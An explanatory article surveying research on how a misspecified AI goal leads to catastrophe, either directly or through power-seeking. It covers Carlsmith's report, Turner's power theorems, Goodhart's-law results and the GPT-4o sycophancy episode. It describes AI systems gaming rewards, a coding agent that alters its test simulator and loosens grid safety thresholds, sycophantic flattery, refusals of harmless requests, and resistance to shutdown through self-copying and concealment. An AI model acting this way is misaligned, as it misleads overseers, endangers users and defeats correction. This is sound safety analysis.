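# Direct harm from a misspecified goal and harm through acquired power in arguments about AI catastrophe

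## Two ways a wrong goal could end in catastrophe

Much of the worry about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) concerns systems that competently do something their designers did not want. Researchers trace many such cases to a misspecified goal, meaning a goal that differs from what the designers intended. The designers may have written down or rewarded the wrong thing, often a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want (such as clicks on an article for interest in it). Or the system may have learned the wrong goal even though its training rewarded the right one.

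A wrong goal could end in catastrophe in two ways. In direct harm, the AI pursues its goal with only the power that people gave it, and the pursuit itself does the damage. In harm through acquired power, the AI first gains or keeps resources and control against people's wishes, because these help it reach the goal, and the damage depends on that step. People who agree that an AI had the wrong goal can still disagree about what went wrong next and what would have prevented the catastrophe.

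Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a philosophical survey of the arguments, reserve the word "catastrophe" for globally devastating harm or threats to human existence, autonomy or potential. They note that self-driving cars have killed pedestrians and AI-generated images have helped misinformation campaigns, but that an AI would probably need much greater power to affect the world to cause a catastrophe. Existential catastrophe is a narrower term, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Joseph Carlsmith (2021), then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, takes this definition from the philosopher Toby Ord in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* Extinction would qualify, but Carlsmith is mainly concerned with AI systems permanently taking control of the future from humans who survive. He treats the claim that this would be an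 existential catastrophe as a separate premise and gives it its own probability.

### From goal to harm

A goal can lead to harm through much the same steps in a machine as in a person or a firm. The agent chooses a plan that it expects to advance its goal, and the means it uses to carry out the plan change the world. The two routes to catastrophe differ in the means the plan requires. If the system needs only what people have already given it, any resulting damage is direct harm. Harm comes through acquired power when the system must first obtain something people have not granted, or keep something they now want back.

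An AI system can be described as having a goal without having a mind like ours. In the DeepMind paper *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) call a system's behaviour consistent with a goal if an observer can view it as performing some task well. The system need not represent the goal internally or want to reach it. Carlsmith's condition is somewhat stricter. He is interested in systems that use a model of the world to make and carry out plans, or that come close enough to doing so that we can predict their behaviour by assuming they do. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, meets this condition, but a thermostat does not.

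He thinks an AI also needs what he calls strategic awareness in order to seek power. Its model of the world must be good enough to answer questions such as what would happen if it had more computing power, or if it tried to stop people from turning it off. AlphaGo lacks this awareness because it models only the game of Go. Direct harm therefore requires less of a system than harm through acquired power does, since a program that doesn't know it can be turned off can still do damage if people have connected it to something important.

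### Misaligned behaviour and power

Carlsmith defines misaligned behaviour as unintended behaviour that arises specifically from problems with a system's objectives. If an AI built to make money on the stock market loses money because it misjudged a share price, the loss is unintended but not misaligned, because the AI was trying to do what its designers wanted and failed through lack of competence. Misaligned behaviour is both unintended and competent. Carlsmith compares it to a heat-seeking missile that chases the wrong target, rather than a nuclear plant that melts down, and to an employee who steals from the company, rather than one who gives a bad presentation. He admits that he has no rigorous way of telling problems with objectives from other problems, and he doubts that the distinction will always be deep or easy to draw.

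*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's plan for making very capable AI safe, draws a similar distinction based on what the system knows. Misalignment is when an AI knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, and a mistake is when it causes harm without realising it. Their example of a mistake, which involves no wrong goal, is an AI agent running a power grid that overloads a transmission line and causes an outage because it does not know the line needs maintenance. Shah, Irpan and colleagues expect severe harm from mistakes to be significantly less likely than severe harm from misalignment or deliberate misuse, because ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, works well when there is no adversary.

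Carlsmith loosely defines power as the type of thing that helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of objective in a given environment. Examples include money, computing resources, access to other systems, influence over people and protection against shutdown. One can also think of power as having options, since an agent with more options is more likely to find a good outcome among them. Carlsmith suggests that "options-seeking" might be a less misleading term than "power-seeking".

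He uses "power-seeking" to mean active efforts by an AI to gain or keep power. It is misaligned when the designers did not intend it and it stems from a problem with the AI's objectives. His examples include an AI that makes backup copies of itself, misleads people about its goals, resists monitoring or retraining, or takes control of factories and laboratories. Some cases are fairly harmless. For example, a robot police officer that pins down the wrong person but otherwise still takes instructions from people has gained a kind of power without threatening anyone's future.

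### The power grid and the two towns

Carlsmith uses an example to separate the two routes. An AI system controls an electrical grid, and its designers intend it to send electricity to two towns, A and B. A problem with its objectives causes it to send electricity only to town A during certain kinds of storm. This behaviour is misaligned because it results from the system's objectives, and it may be quite harmful to the people of town B, but Carlsmith thinks it poses no threat to the entire future.

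Carlsmith then notes that the system is not hacking into more computing resources to calculate better how to get electricity to town A, or resisting when people try to remove its influence over the grid. Either would have been misaligned power-seeking, even though the goal would have been no more flawed. The system would have gained power that nobody gave it by hacking, or kept power that people had given it and now wanted back by resisting. He thinks the original system is much less dangerous than one that did these things, largely because people can more easily stop a system that does not work against them.

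The grid controller in Carlsmith's original example already has some power, since it decides whether two towns have electricity. But people knowingly gave it that power, and the damage it can do without seeking more depends on how much they gave it. The harm in the example is limited partly because the grid is small.

Later in his report, Carlsmith returns to the grid example and makes the system far more capable. It now plans strategically and understands how power would help it, but its goal is still to send electricity only to town A. Even this system might not seek power. Training might have left it with habits of thought that never lead it to consider seeking power, or plans for doing so might score very low on its own criteria. Carlsmith takes this possibility seriously, since training will presumably select against any power-seeking that developers can observe. He also finds it delicate,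 because the system would have to keep rejecting or overlooking a useful means that it is able to recognise.

So the step from a wrong goal to power-seeking rests on an empirical thesis rather than on the definitions. Writers on AI risk call this thesis instrumental convergence, and it holds that agents with very different goals will tend to seek the same means, above all power. In a February 2025 essay, Carlsmith wrote that he had left this idea too amorphous in some of his earlier work. He now argues that an AI may not seek power even if power would be of some use to it, because it must also prefer the attempt, with its risks, to its best alternative.

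### Where a wrong goal comes from

Developers mostly train present-day systems rather than writing goals into them. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, the system acts, a reward signal scores the result, and the training process adjusts the system to score better next time. A system can end up with a wrong goal because the scores were wrong, or because it learned the wrong thing from correct scores.

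A wrong score usually leads to specification gaming, also known as reward hacking. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define it as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one of their cases, researchers wanted an agent to stack a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the red block over, which raised the bottom face and earned the reward without stacking the blocks. Using human judgment instead of a formula does not remove the problem. An agent trained on human feedback to grasp an object learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that the person scoring it believed it had taken hold. Krakovna and colleagues attribute such results to the specification, not the learning algorithm. They add that better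 algorithms can make the problem worse, since a stronger learner may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would miss.

Researchers use the term goal misgeneralization for cases where a system learns the wrong goal even though its score is right. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives a simple example in which an agent in a game receives a reward if and only if it collects a coin, but learns to go to the end of the level. The two goals nearly always led to the same behaviour during training, so the error did not show in the agent's score, but they led to different behaviour afterwards.

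In the 2022 DeepMind paper, Shah and colleagues describe a more elaborate case, which also shows why a wrong goal can be worse than a breakdown. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order that it did not know at the outset. During training, an expert bot visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then replaced the expert with a bot that always took a wrong order. The agent followed this bot too, steering skilfully round obstacles while collecting repeated penalties that it could observe. In a separate test, they turned the agent's view upside down, and it got stuck. An agent that did nothing or moved at random would usually have scored 0 or 1, whereas the agent that competently pursued the wrong goal scored well below zero.

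Better rewards are the obvious remedy for specification gaming, but they cannot fix goal misgeneralization, where the rewards were already correct. More varied training can help there. In another of the paper's experiments, an agent had to collect apples and avoid monsters, and could pick up shields for protection. Agents trained only on short episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, kept gathering shields after the monsters were gone and so collected fewer apples. Agents trained on longer episodes, which included periods without monsters, largely stopped. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* points out that both faults can occur in one system, when developers specify a goal imperfectly and it also generalises badly.

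### Why the wrong goal and the search for power are not rival causes

Neither fault determines which route follows. The system that flipped the Lego block gamed its specification without seeking power. Krakovna and colleagues also imagine a very advanced system that games its specification by hijacking the computer it runs on and setting its own reward signal to a high value, which would give it control that nobody meant it to have.

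Goal misgeneralization can also cause harm either directly or through acquired power. Shah and colleagues put an agent in a simulated world where it earned rewards by chopping trees, and where trees grew back faster the more of them were left. Early on, getting better at chopping always increased its reward, and the agent became so good at it that it cleared most of its worlds completely before it learned restraint. In runs where the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the agent drove the trees extinct. The damage was irreversible, though only to a toy world, and the agent caused it using only the abilities its designers had given it. Carlsmith's report describes the power-seeking version. A system with almost any long-term goal may have reason to behave well in training, because good behaviour leads to deployment and deployment leads to greater power. Developers who select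 for good behaviour might then pick systems that behave well only to gain power later.

A misspecified goal and power-seeking are therefore different steps in one causal chain, in which the goal is the motive and power-seeking is the means. When both are involved in a disaster, the useful question is whether it could have happened without the power-seeking.

That bears on two disputes. One is about the field's best-known thought experiments, an AI that maximizes smiles and an AI that maximizes paperclips, and which route each illustrates. The other is about which route is more likely to end in existential catastrophe. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found the evidence on the second dispute still insufficient to determine reliably whether and how the capabilities and tendencies of current systems would grow into a loss of control. Carlsmith regards power-seeking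 as the most salient route. But Bales and colleagues observe that people might voluntarily give capable systems significant power because the systems are useful, as when a military hands an AI control of its drones. An AI with the wrong goal would then have less need to seize power.

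## How pursuing a proxy does harm by itself

People choose a proxy because it correlates with something they care about, but the economist Charles Goodhart remarked in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it in order to control something. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its usual form, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, 2024). The law doesn't specify how bad the result will be. Further effort to raise the measure may achieve nothing, or it may destroy what the measure was meant to track.

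Within the range people have already seen, the usual ways of raising a proxy also raise the goal it stands for. A system that searches harder finds other ways to raise the proxy, and some of these use up things that people value but the proxy leaves out. The system's score doesn't include this loss, so the system has no reason to stop as the loss grows. It can cause this destruction without seeking power at any point.

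### An illustration with two goods

Suppose that people value two goods, a and b, and that their welfare is ln a + ln b. Both goods draw on the same ten units of a resource, so a + b = 10. Because of the logarithms, each extra unit of a good adds less welfare than the one before, and no amount of one good can make up for having none of the other. An AI controls all ten units and pursues a proxy that counts only a.

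| a | b | Welfare | Gain per extra unit of a | Loss per unit of b given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.77 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 | 0.11 | 1.00 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | -0.01 | 0.10 | 10 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | -2.30 | 0.10 | 100 |

The last two columns give the rate of gain or loss at each point. As the AI moves from a = 2 to a = 5, the proxy and welfare rise together, so an observer might reasonably conclude that a is a good measure. Beyond 5, welfare falls as the proxy keeps rising. Moving from 5 to 9 lowers welfare by about 1.02. Moving from 9 to 9.9 lowers it by another 2.21, although the proxy rises by less than one unit. Welfare falls without limit as a approaches 10.

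The harm arises because the proxy omits b, because a and b share a resource, and because each further unit of b given up lowers welfare more than the last. If welfare were simply a + b, it would stay at 10 whatever the AI did, and omitting b would do no harm. The harm also depends on the AI controlling all ten units, since an AI that held only some of them could not reduce b to zero.

### The general result

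Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a general version of this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a human cares about L attributes of the world, and more of each is always better. A constraint limits which combinations are possible, so increasing one attribute eventually requires reducing another. The human cannot list everything that matters, and gives a robot a proxy that depends on only J of the attributes, where J < L. The robot changes the world step by step and eventually pushes the proxy as high as the constraint allows, but the human knows nothing else about the path it will take.

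Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and utility is the sum of the four. Because users' attention and screen space are finite, the model caps the sum of the four squared values at 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being extremely hard, so the designers put only revenue and engagement quality into the proxy. As the system optimizes the proxy, utility rises at first, levels off and then drops quickly. The same thing happened with every other pair of attributes they tried. Utility drops because the ranking that maximizes revenue plus engagement quality puts those two at about 7.1 each and the other two at zero, for a total of about 14.1. An even split puts each attribute at 5, for a total of 20.

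A first theorem shows that if the robot's changes settle into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lowest possible value there. Otherwise the robot could raise its score by lowering a missing attribute a little to increase one that the proxy includes. This alone need not be a disaster, because the lowest possible value might be tolerable.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives two conditions under which the robot will eventually push utility below any given level, however low, whichever attributes the proxy includes. The first is that the possible states with at least that much utility form a compact set, which here means roughly that they do not stretch off to infinity. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell loosely describe this as a world in which going too far in any direction leads to something either impossible or undesirable. The second is that at least one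 omitted attribute can fall far enough. In the illustration, b can fall to zero, where the logarithm has no lower limit. The version with welfare a + b fails the first condition, because ever more of a could make up for ever less of b.

Compactness is necessary as well as sufficient, because where it fails, a robot can maximize some incomplete proxy while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of an attribute as the utility gained from a little more of it, relative to how much of the constraint that uses up. Under some technical assumptions, compactness holds if sensitivity falls towards zero as an attribute grows. Diminishing returns and rising costs are both common and both produce this pattern, so the first condition is not unusual.

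The assumption about control is far less ordinary. The human in the model can change the world only through the robot, while the robot can change every attribute, has no competitors, and continues until it has finished. In effect, the AI controls the whole state of the world from the start. The theorem therefore shows that a slightly incomplete goal can be ruinous when the AI pursuing it has total control, but it doesn't address how an AI would gain that control. Someone who thinks power-seeking is the main danger can accept the proof and reply that the danger lies in the AI having the control that the model assumes.

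### Remedies and what they require

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. The first is to limit the robot's impact by requiring it to leave every attribute outside the proxy unchanged, so that any gain in the proxy is a gain in utility. They concede that this is hard to do in practice, since the attributes to protect are numerous and mostly unknown. It can also prevent the robot from doing much. In the illustration, all ten units are in use, so a robot that had to hold b constant could not raise a at all.

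The second remedy is regular human intervention. At fixed intervals the human checks the state of the world and keeps the proxy, replaces it or switches the robot off. In the worst case this achieves nothing, because a robot might destroy a huge amount of an unprotected attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy, so the human does best to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot is efficient, meaning it reduces an omitted attribute only to increase one in the proxy. The human can then put the attributes with the highest current sensitivity into the proxy, and utility will rise until the world has moved some distance. The human picks again before that point. Starting from a = 2 and b = 8, the human would choose a, since an extra unit of a is worth four times as much as an extra unit of b, and would stop the robot at a = 5, where an extra unit of either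 is worth the same.

Each remedy alone improves on the starting point but does not reach the best possible state. In theory, combining them does, if at each step the proxy consists of the most and the least sensitive attributes and the robot holds the rest constant.

Having people update the proxy works only if the robot changes the world slowly enough for them to react and does not hinder their ability to change the proxy. A robot that resisted a new proxy would be holding on to power in Carlsmith's sense. So the most practical remedy for a bad proxy works only if the AI is not also seeking power, and an AI that does seek power can make a correctable mistake permanent.

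### Whether designers could write a good enough proxy in advance

Designers could try to specify the goal more completely at the start instead of relying on later corrections. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) tried to work out how much designers would have to specify. They consider objectives that depend only on outcomes, not on the actions that lead to them, and that designers fix before the agent learns about its environment. They assume a very capable agent that knows its environment and picks whatever policy maximizes the proxy.

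Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparing two ignorant approaches. A robot that runs an untrained network will probably fall over, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximizes a randomly chosen objective would change the world beyond recognition. They count an outcome as catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold between the values of these two results. On their account, random behaviour is safe, and a catastrophe of this kind requires competence.

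Marklund and colleagues' main theorem gives a lower bound on how many bits of information about people's preferences a safe proxy must contain. The bound is the product of two factors. One grows as safe outcomes become rarer among all outcomes. The other is 1/p, where p is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. The second factor arises because the designers do not know beforehand which outcomes the agent will be able to reach, so they need a long list of safe ones. For a coding agent whose "outcome" is the entire future record of its prompts, data and logs, Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that the list might need millions or billions of entries.

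How worrying this is depends on the numbers. In Marklund and colleagues' simplest case, if one outcome in a thousand is safe, the agent can reach any given outcome with a probability of one in a million, and the designers want at least an even chance of safety, the formula requires only about four million bits, or half a megabyte. The requirement becomes prohibitive if safe outcomes are vastly rarer, as Marklund and colleagues believe they are in complex environments. Their basic theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome gives no information about similar ones. They relax this by letting the agent generalize perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not between them, and they leave more realistic generalization to later work. Reward models trained on human judgments generalize in messier ways, so the size of the true requirement remains an open question. Marklund and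 colleagues also say it is unclear whether earlier scenarios of catastrophic reward hacking, including that of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, are easy to avoid.

The most concrete scenario from Marklund and colleagues resembles Carlsmith's grid controller. A utility company uses a coding agent to maintain the software that runs an energy grid, and scores it on the number of outages and on whether its code passes regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when sensor readings cross a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, and outages fall. To keep passing the tests, it alters the simulator. The agent's scores are now excellent, but the grid is at serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. If the company had already given the agent access to the simulator, the agent needed no additional power to do this, although tampering with the test comes close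 to evading oversight. The company could easily forbid this trick once it knew about it, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

They also prove a more encouraging result. Under a weak condition, given any information about people's preferences, however little, some proxy does better than an uninformed policy if it is optimized mildly enough. Developers already moderate optimization by stopping training early or by keeping the trained model close to the one they started from.

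### When over-optimization harms and when it only wastes effort

The second of these safeguards is important in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training chatbots. People compare pairs of answers, developers train a reward model to predict their choices, and the chatbot learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A penalty discourages the chatbot from moving too far from the original model, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between their probabilities. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) asked in *Catastrophic Goodhart* whether this penalty can make up for errors in the reward model.

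In one model, the proxy reward is the sum of true utility and an error. Whether selecting for higher proxy scores raises utility depends largely on how often the error takes extreme values. In a light-tailed distribution, such as the bell curve, extreme values become rare very quickly. In a heavy-tailed distribution, such as that of financial returns, their probability shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. When the error is heavy-tailed and utility is not, an extremely high score almost always comes from an extremely large error. Selecting for higher and higher scores then yields outputs whose utility is, on average, no better than without selection. When the error is light-tailed and independent of utility, and utility has no upper limit, harder selection makes utility rise without limit.

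The penalty fails in the heavy-tailed case because a policy can raise its average reward through rare events while adding little KL divergence. For example, a chatbot that gives a one-in-a-thousand chance to outputs scoring 10,000 points above normal raises its average reward by at least ten points. Under one heavy-tailed distribution, the original model would have produced such outputs with a probability of one in a trillion, and the KL divergence is only about 0.02. Under an exponential distribution, which counts as light-tailed, it is about 10. If the chatbot instead produces outputs scoring a million points above normal once in 100,000 outputs, the average gain is again at least ten points, but the divergence falls to about 0.0003 in the heavy-tailed case and stays near 10 in the exponential case.

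Kwa and colleagues call this failure "catastrophic Goodhart", but its result is wasted effort. The chatbot gets an enormous score but is only about as useful as the model it started from. El-Mhamdi and Hoang find a similar pattern when the goal has an upper limit. With an exponential error, optimizing the measure improves the goal up to a plateau, after which further effort is useless. With a power-law error, a kind of heavy tail, the goal improves and then drops sharply back towards its level without any optimization. People lose the earlier gains but do not end up worse off than when they started.

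Optimizing a measure makes the goal worse only if the error depends on the goal, so that the outputs with the largest errors are also the worst ones. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every value of the goal, but has thicker tails where the goal is worse. Optimizing the measure then drives the goal towards minus infinity. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption, needed in most earlier proofs, that the error is independent of the goal. When both follow bell curves and the goal varies more, the goal keeps rising even though its correlation with the measure fades to zero. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case benign. In another case, a heavy-tailed error tends to be largest where the goal is lowest, and optimizing the measure takes the goal to its minimum.

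The illustration with a and b is one of the harmful cases. If the error is the proxy minus welfare, it is about 1.8 at a = 5 and about 9.9 at a = 9.9, so the error is largest where welfare is lowest. This happens because a and b share a resource, and the AI raises the proxy by using up what welfare depends on. The same distinction is useful for sorting real cases. If a system can inflate its score without affecting anything people value, people mostly lose the benefit they hoped for. The danger comes from systems that raise their score by using up something people value that the score leaves out.

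El-Mhamdi and Hoang use a small simulation to show how easily this can happen. A recommender adjusts its content to what a user says they want, and those stated wishes drift towards what the user has already consumed. The measure used to choose among versions of the recommender underestimates this drift. Among 100,000 randomly drawn versions, the measure and the true goal had a correlation of 0.8, which most people would consider good. Yet the version with the highest measure scored 986 on the true goal, less than 2 percent of the best version's 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang take this simple model as a sign that feedback between an algorithm and its users raises the risk, not as compelling evidence about real platforms.

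Heavy tails have proved harder to find in real reward models. Kwa and colleagues tested two open-source models by scoring tens of thousands of random or model-written sequences and by searching for sequences with unusually high rewards. The scores mostly looked light-tailed. Exploiting the best sequences from the search would have raised the average reward by about 0.03 while requiring an enormous KL divergence. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (April 2026) still used artificially heavy-tailed signals in its experiments, because common open-source reward models look roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts. Neither result rules out heavy tails in commercial developers' reward systems, or in tasks such as trading where the true reward is heavy-tailed.

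Over-optimization still happens with these light-tailed models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that real quality usually improves and then declines while the score keeps rising. Typical symptoms are long, confident answers that score well without being more helpful, and refusals of harmless requests. Kwa and colleagues suspect that in such cases the score's errors depend on quality, because training for high error brings out features that people dislike. They also mention other explanations, including tails heavier than they could detect.

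### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes AI sycophancy as a pattern in which a model single-mindedly pursues human approval. Most of what outsiders know about the cause comes from OpenAI, first in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and then in the longer *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025).

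OpenAI trains its chat models with several weighted reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, helpful and safe and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI's early, provisional assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

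According to OpenAI, GPT-4o not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions, which raised concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance. One user complained on the company's community forum, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, that the model called people brilliant, visionary and sometimes even divine. According to OpenAI's first statement, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

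Offline evaluations of the update generally looked good, and in a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new model. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and chose to launch because of the positive results. The trial was poorly suited to detecting sycophancy because its results were based partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and on which answers people preferred, and training had just given more weight to the same kind of approval. A check that uses nearly the same proxy as the training will tend to miss whatever the proxy leaves out.

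OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had made it clear that something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation, to reduce the effect quickly. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours and was complete about five days after the release began.

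The case fits direct harm closely. The proxy was users' immediate approval, which left out honesty and users' longer-term interests. A single answer often cannot both please someone and tell them what they need to hear, so the two compete much as a and b do. The model gained no power, and OpenAI reports no attempt by it to obtain new access, copy itself or resist the rollback. Whether reward hacking can spread to other kinds of misconduct is a separate question. The fix took days because OpenAI controlled the servers, had kept the previous version and could change the objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend this kind of human updating. The company plans to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which is a better proxy but will also need monitoring.

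The quick rollback limited the harm but didn't undo it, since nobody can take back advice that a distressed person has already followed. The rollback was quick partly because the sycophancy showed up in ordinary conversations, which a great many people were reading. Loosened safety thresholds in a power grid's software, by contrast, might cause no visible problem until a blackout, and until then fewer outages and passing tests would suggest that the software was working well. In a case like that, an AI with only the access people gave it could do serious damage before anyone had a reason to correct it.

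## How a wrong goal can lead an AI to seek power

The coding agent that loosened the safety thresholds on an energy grid did its damage with access the company had already given it. If an engineer noticed the problem and tried to revoke that access, an agent whose goal is to keep recorded outages low would have a reason to resist, because it could not keep the count down without access. It might copy itself to another server or conceal its changes.

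According to the thesis of instrumental convergence, agents with a very wide range of goals have reasons to pursue many of the same means. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its best-known early statements, in 2008 and 2012. The means they list include staying in existence, preventing changes to one's goals, improving one's own thinking, developing technology and acquiring resources. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, illustrates the reason to stay in existence with a robot that has to fetch coffee, which it cannot do if it is switched off.

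### Carlsmith's version of the thesis

Carlsmith limits the thesis to systems that plan, have strategic awareness, and outperform the best humans at some task that gives real power, such as hacking, scientific research or persuasion. He argues that if such a system plans strategically in pursuit of a problematic objective, we should expect by default that in some circumstances it would also seek power its designers did not intend it to have.

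The thesis is weaker than it may sound, because the circumstances include any input that the laws of physics allow. It could be true of a system that never seeks power in actual use because the right opportunity never arises. Developers can try to prevent power-seeking in practice by controlling the situations a system meets as well as its objectives. Carlsmith still considers it a warning sign if a system would seize power from its makers in some possible situation, even one they expect to avoid.

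His main reason for the thesis is that power, as he defines it, is bound to be useful to many kinds of agent. The definition does not settle whether money, computing resources and influence count as power, but experience suggests that they do. Even in a simulated game of hide-and-seek, agents that OpenAI rewarded only for hiding or finding learned to take control of blocks and ramps.

Critics object that most people understand what power could do for them, yet do not try to take over anything. Carlsmith replies that people's restraint depends on their circumstances. Few people devote their lives to starting a billion-dollar company, because it takes great effort and is unlikely to succeed, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar check. People also have roughly the same abilities as their peers, face laws and social pressure, and often have moral objections to the means.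 An AI might have much greater abilities and fewer constraints.

Another objection is that humans seek power because evolution rewarded it, and AI systems will not share that history. Carlsmith points out that the argument starts from the usefulness of power, not from human nature, and power would be just as useful to a planner with a different origin. He takes the objection more seriously when critics use it to suggest that developers could train the tendency away, since evolution never selected against it.

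### A mathematical definition of power

Researchers have tried to replace the informal argument with a proof. Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed a widely used definition of power in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). They work with a simplified world in which an agent moves among a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. The power of a state s is

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)]

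The reward function R represents one possible goal by giving each state s a number R(s), the reward for being in that state. The discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. A reward one step away counts γ times as much as one now, and a reward two steps away counts γ² times as much. V*(s) is the largest discounted total reward under R that the agent can collect starting from s. E is the average over many possible goals, each weighted by its probability.

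The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent receives that reward whatever it does next, while power concerns only what it can still influence. The factor (1 − γ)/γ keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. For example, an agent that receives a reward of 1 at every future step collects γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ), and multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ gives 1. POWER is therefore a kind of average reward per step, taken over all the goals an agent might have. To reach this definition, Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), starts from the plain average of V*(s), which captures an agent's ability to achieve a range of goals but has problems as a measure of power.

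A small case shows how the definition works. An agent has two choices. The first leads to one end state, where the agent stays forever. The second lets it pick one of three other end states and stay there. We don't know the agent's goal, so we draw the reward of each end state at random, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely.

After the first choice, the agent receives the reward of the single end state, which is 0.5 on average, so the POWER of that position is 0.5. After the second choice, it can pick the best of three end states. The chance that all three rewards fall below some value x is x³, so the largest reward is 0.75 on average, and the POWER of that position is 0.75. Each of the four end states is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the second choice is best for three quarters of goals. If the second choice leads to n end states instead of three, both the POWER of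 the resulting position and the share of goals for which that choice is best are n/(n + 1).

The argument does not require a uniform draw. The philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of the argument, gives a simplified version of the general result in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). If one position offers at least the same possibilities as another, up to a relabelling of the states, then it has at least as much power for most ways of shuffling the rewards among the states. In the small case, the rewards 4, 3, 2 and 1 can be assigned to the four end states in 24 orders, and the highest reward lands among the three grouped end states in 18 of them. Turner and colleagues also prove that moving towards the larger set of possibilities tends to be the best action.

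Being switched off resembles the first choice. In Turner and colleagues' model, it is a single state that the agent can never leave, so most goals favour avoiding it if the alternative offers more possibilities. From this, they conjecture that agents that care almost as much about the distant future as about the present will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. This is an extrapolation from their theorem, which covers only the preference for keeping options open.

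### The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture

An agent can gain power without taking it from anyone, for example by learning a new skill. But Turner argues that agents come into conflict once they gain enough power, because most goals need resources and the same resources cannot serve everyone. He imagines two agents with identical reward functions, each rewarded for its own power. Each could achieve more if the other were out of the way, so they are not allies. The same is true of an agent that makes paperclips and one that makes staples, even though neither bears the other ill will.

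This led Turner to the Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture, which holds that when a goal is out of line with what people want, the best plan for achieving it tends to be catastrophic because power is useful. By a catastrophe for someone, Turner means the destruction of their ability to get what they want. An asteroid strike would be a catastrophe for almost every person and animal on Earth.

The conjecture rests on two claims. The first is that humanity's long-term prospects stay reasonably good as long as it keeps control over its future, because people who have energy, resources, time and competence can rebuild and correct their mistakes. The second is that, realistically, an AI has an incentive to take control away from people only to gain power for its own goal. If both hold, a wrong goal becomes catastrophic mainly through the power the AI acquires.

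Turner allows for exceptions. For some wrong goals the best plan is to do nothing, so the system is useless and harmless. An "evil" goal, under which human suffering is valuable in itself, would make a catastrophic plan best even if power had no further use. He also accepts that an AI could cause a catastrophe in other ways, for example by mismanaging a power grid and setting off a nuclear war. The conjecture concerns what usually makes catastrophic plans optimal, so it doesn't exclude such accidents. It also doesn't cover harm from many people deploying many systems at once, because Turner considers a single capable AI.

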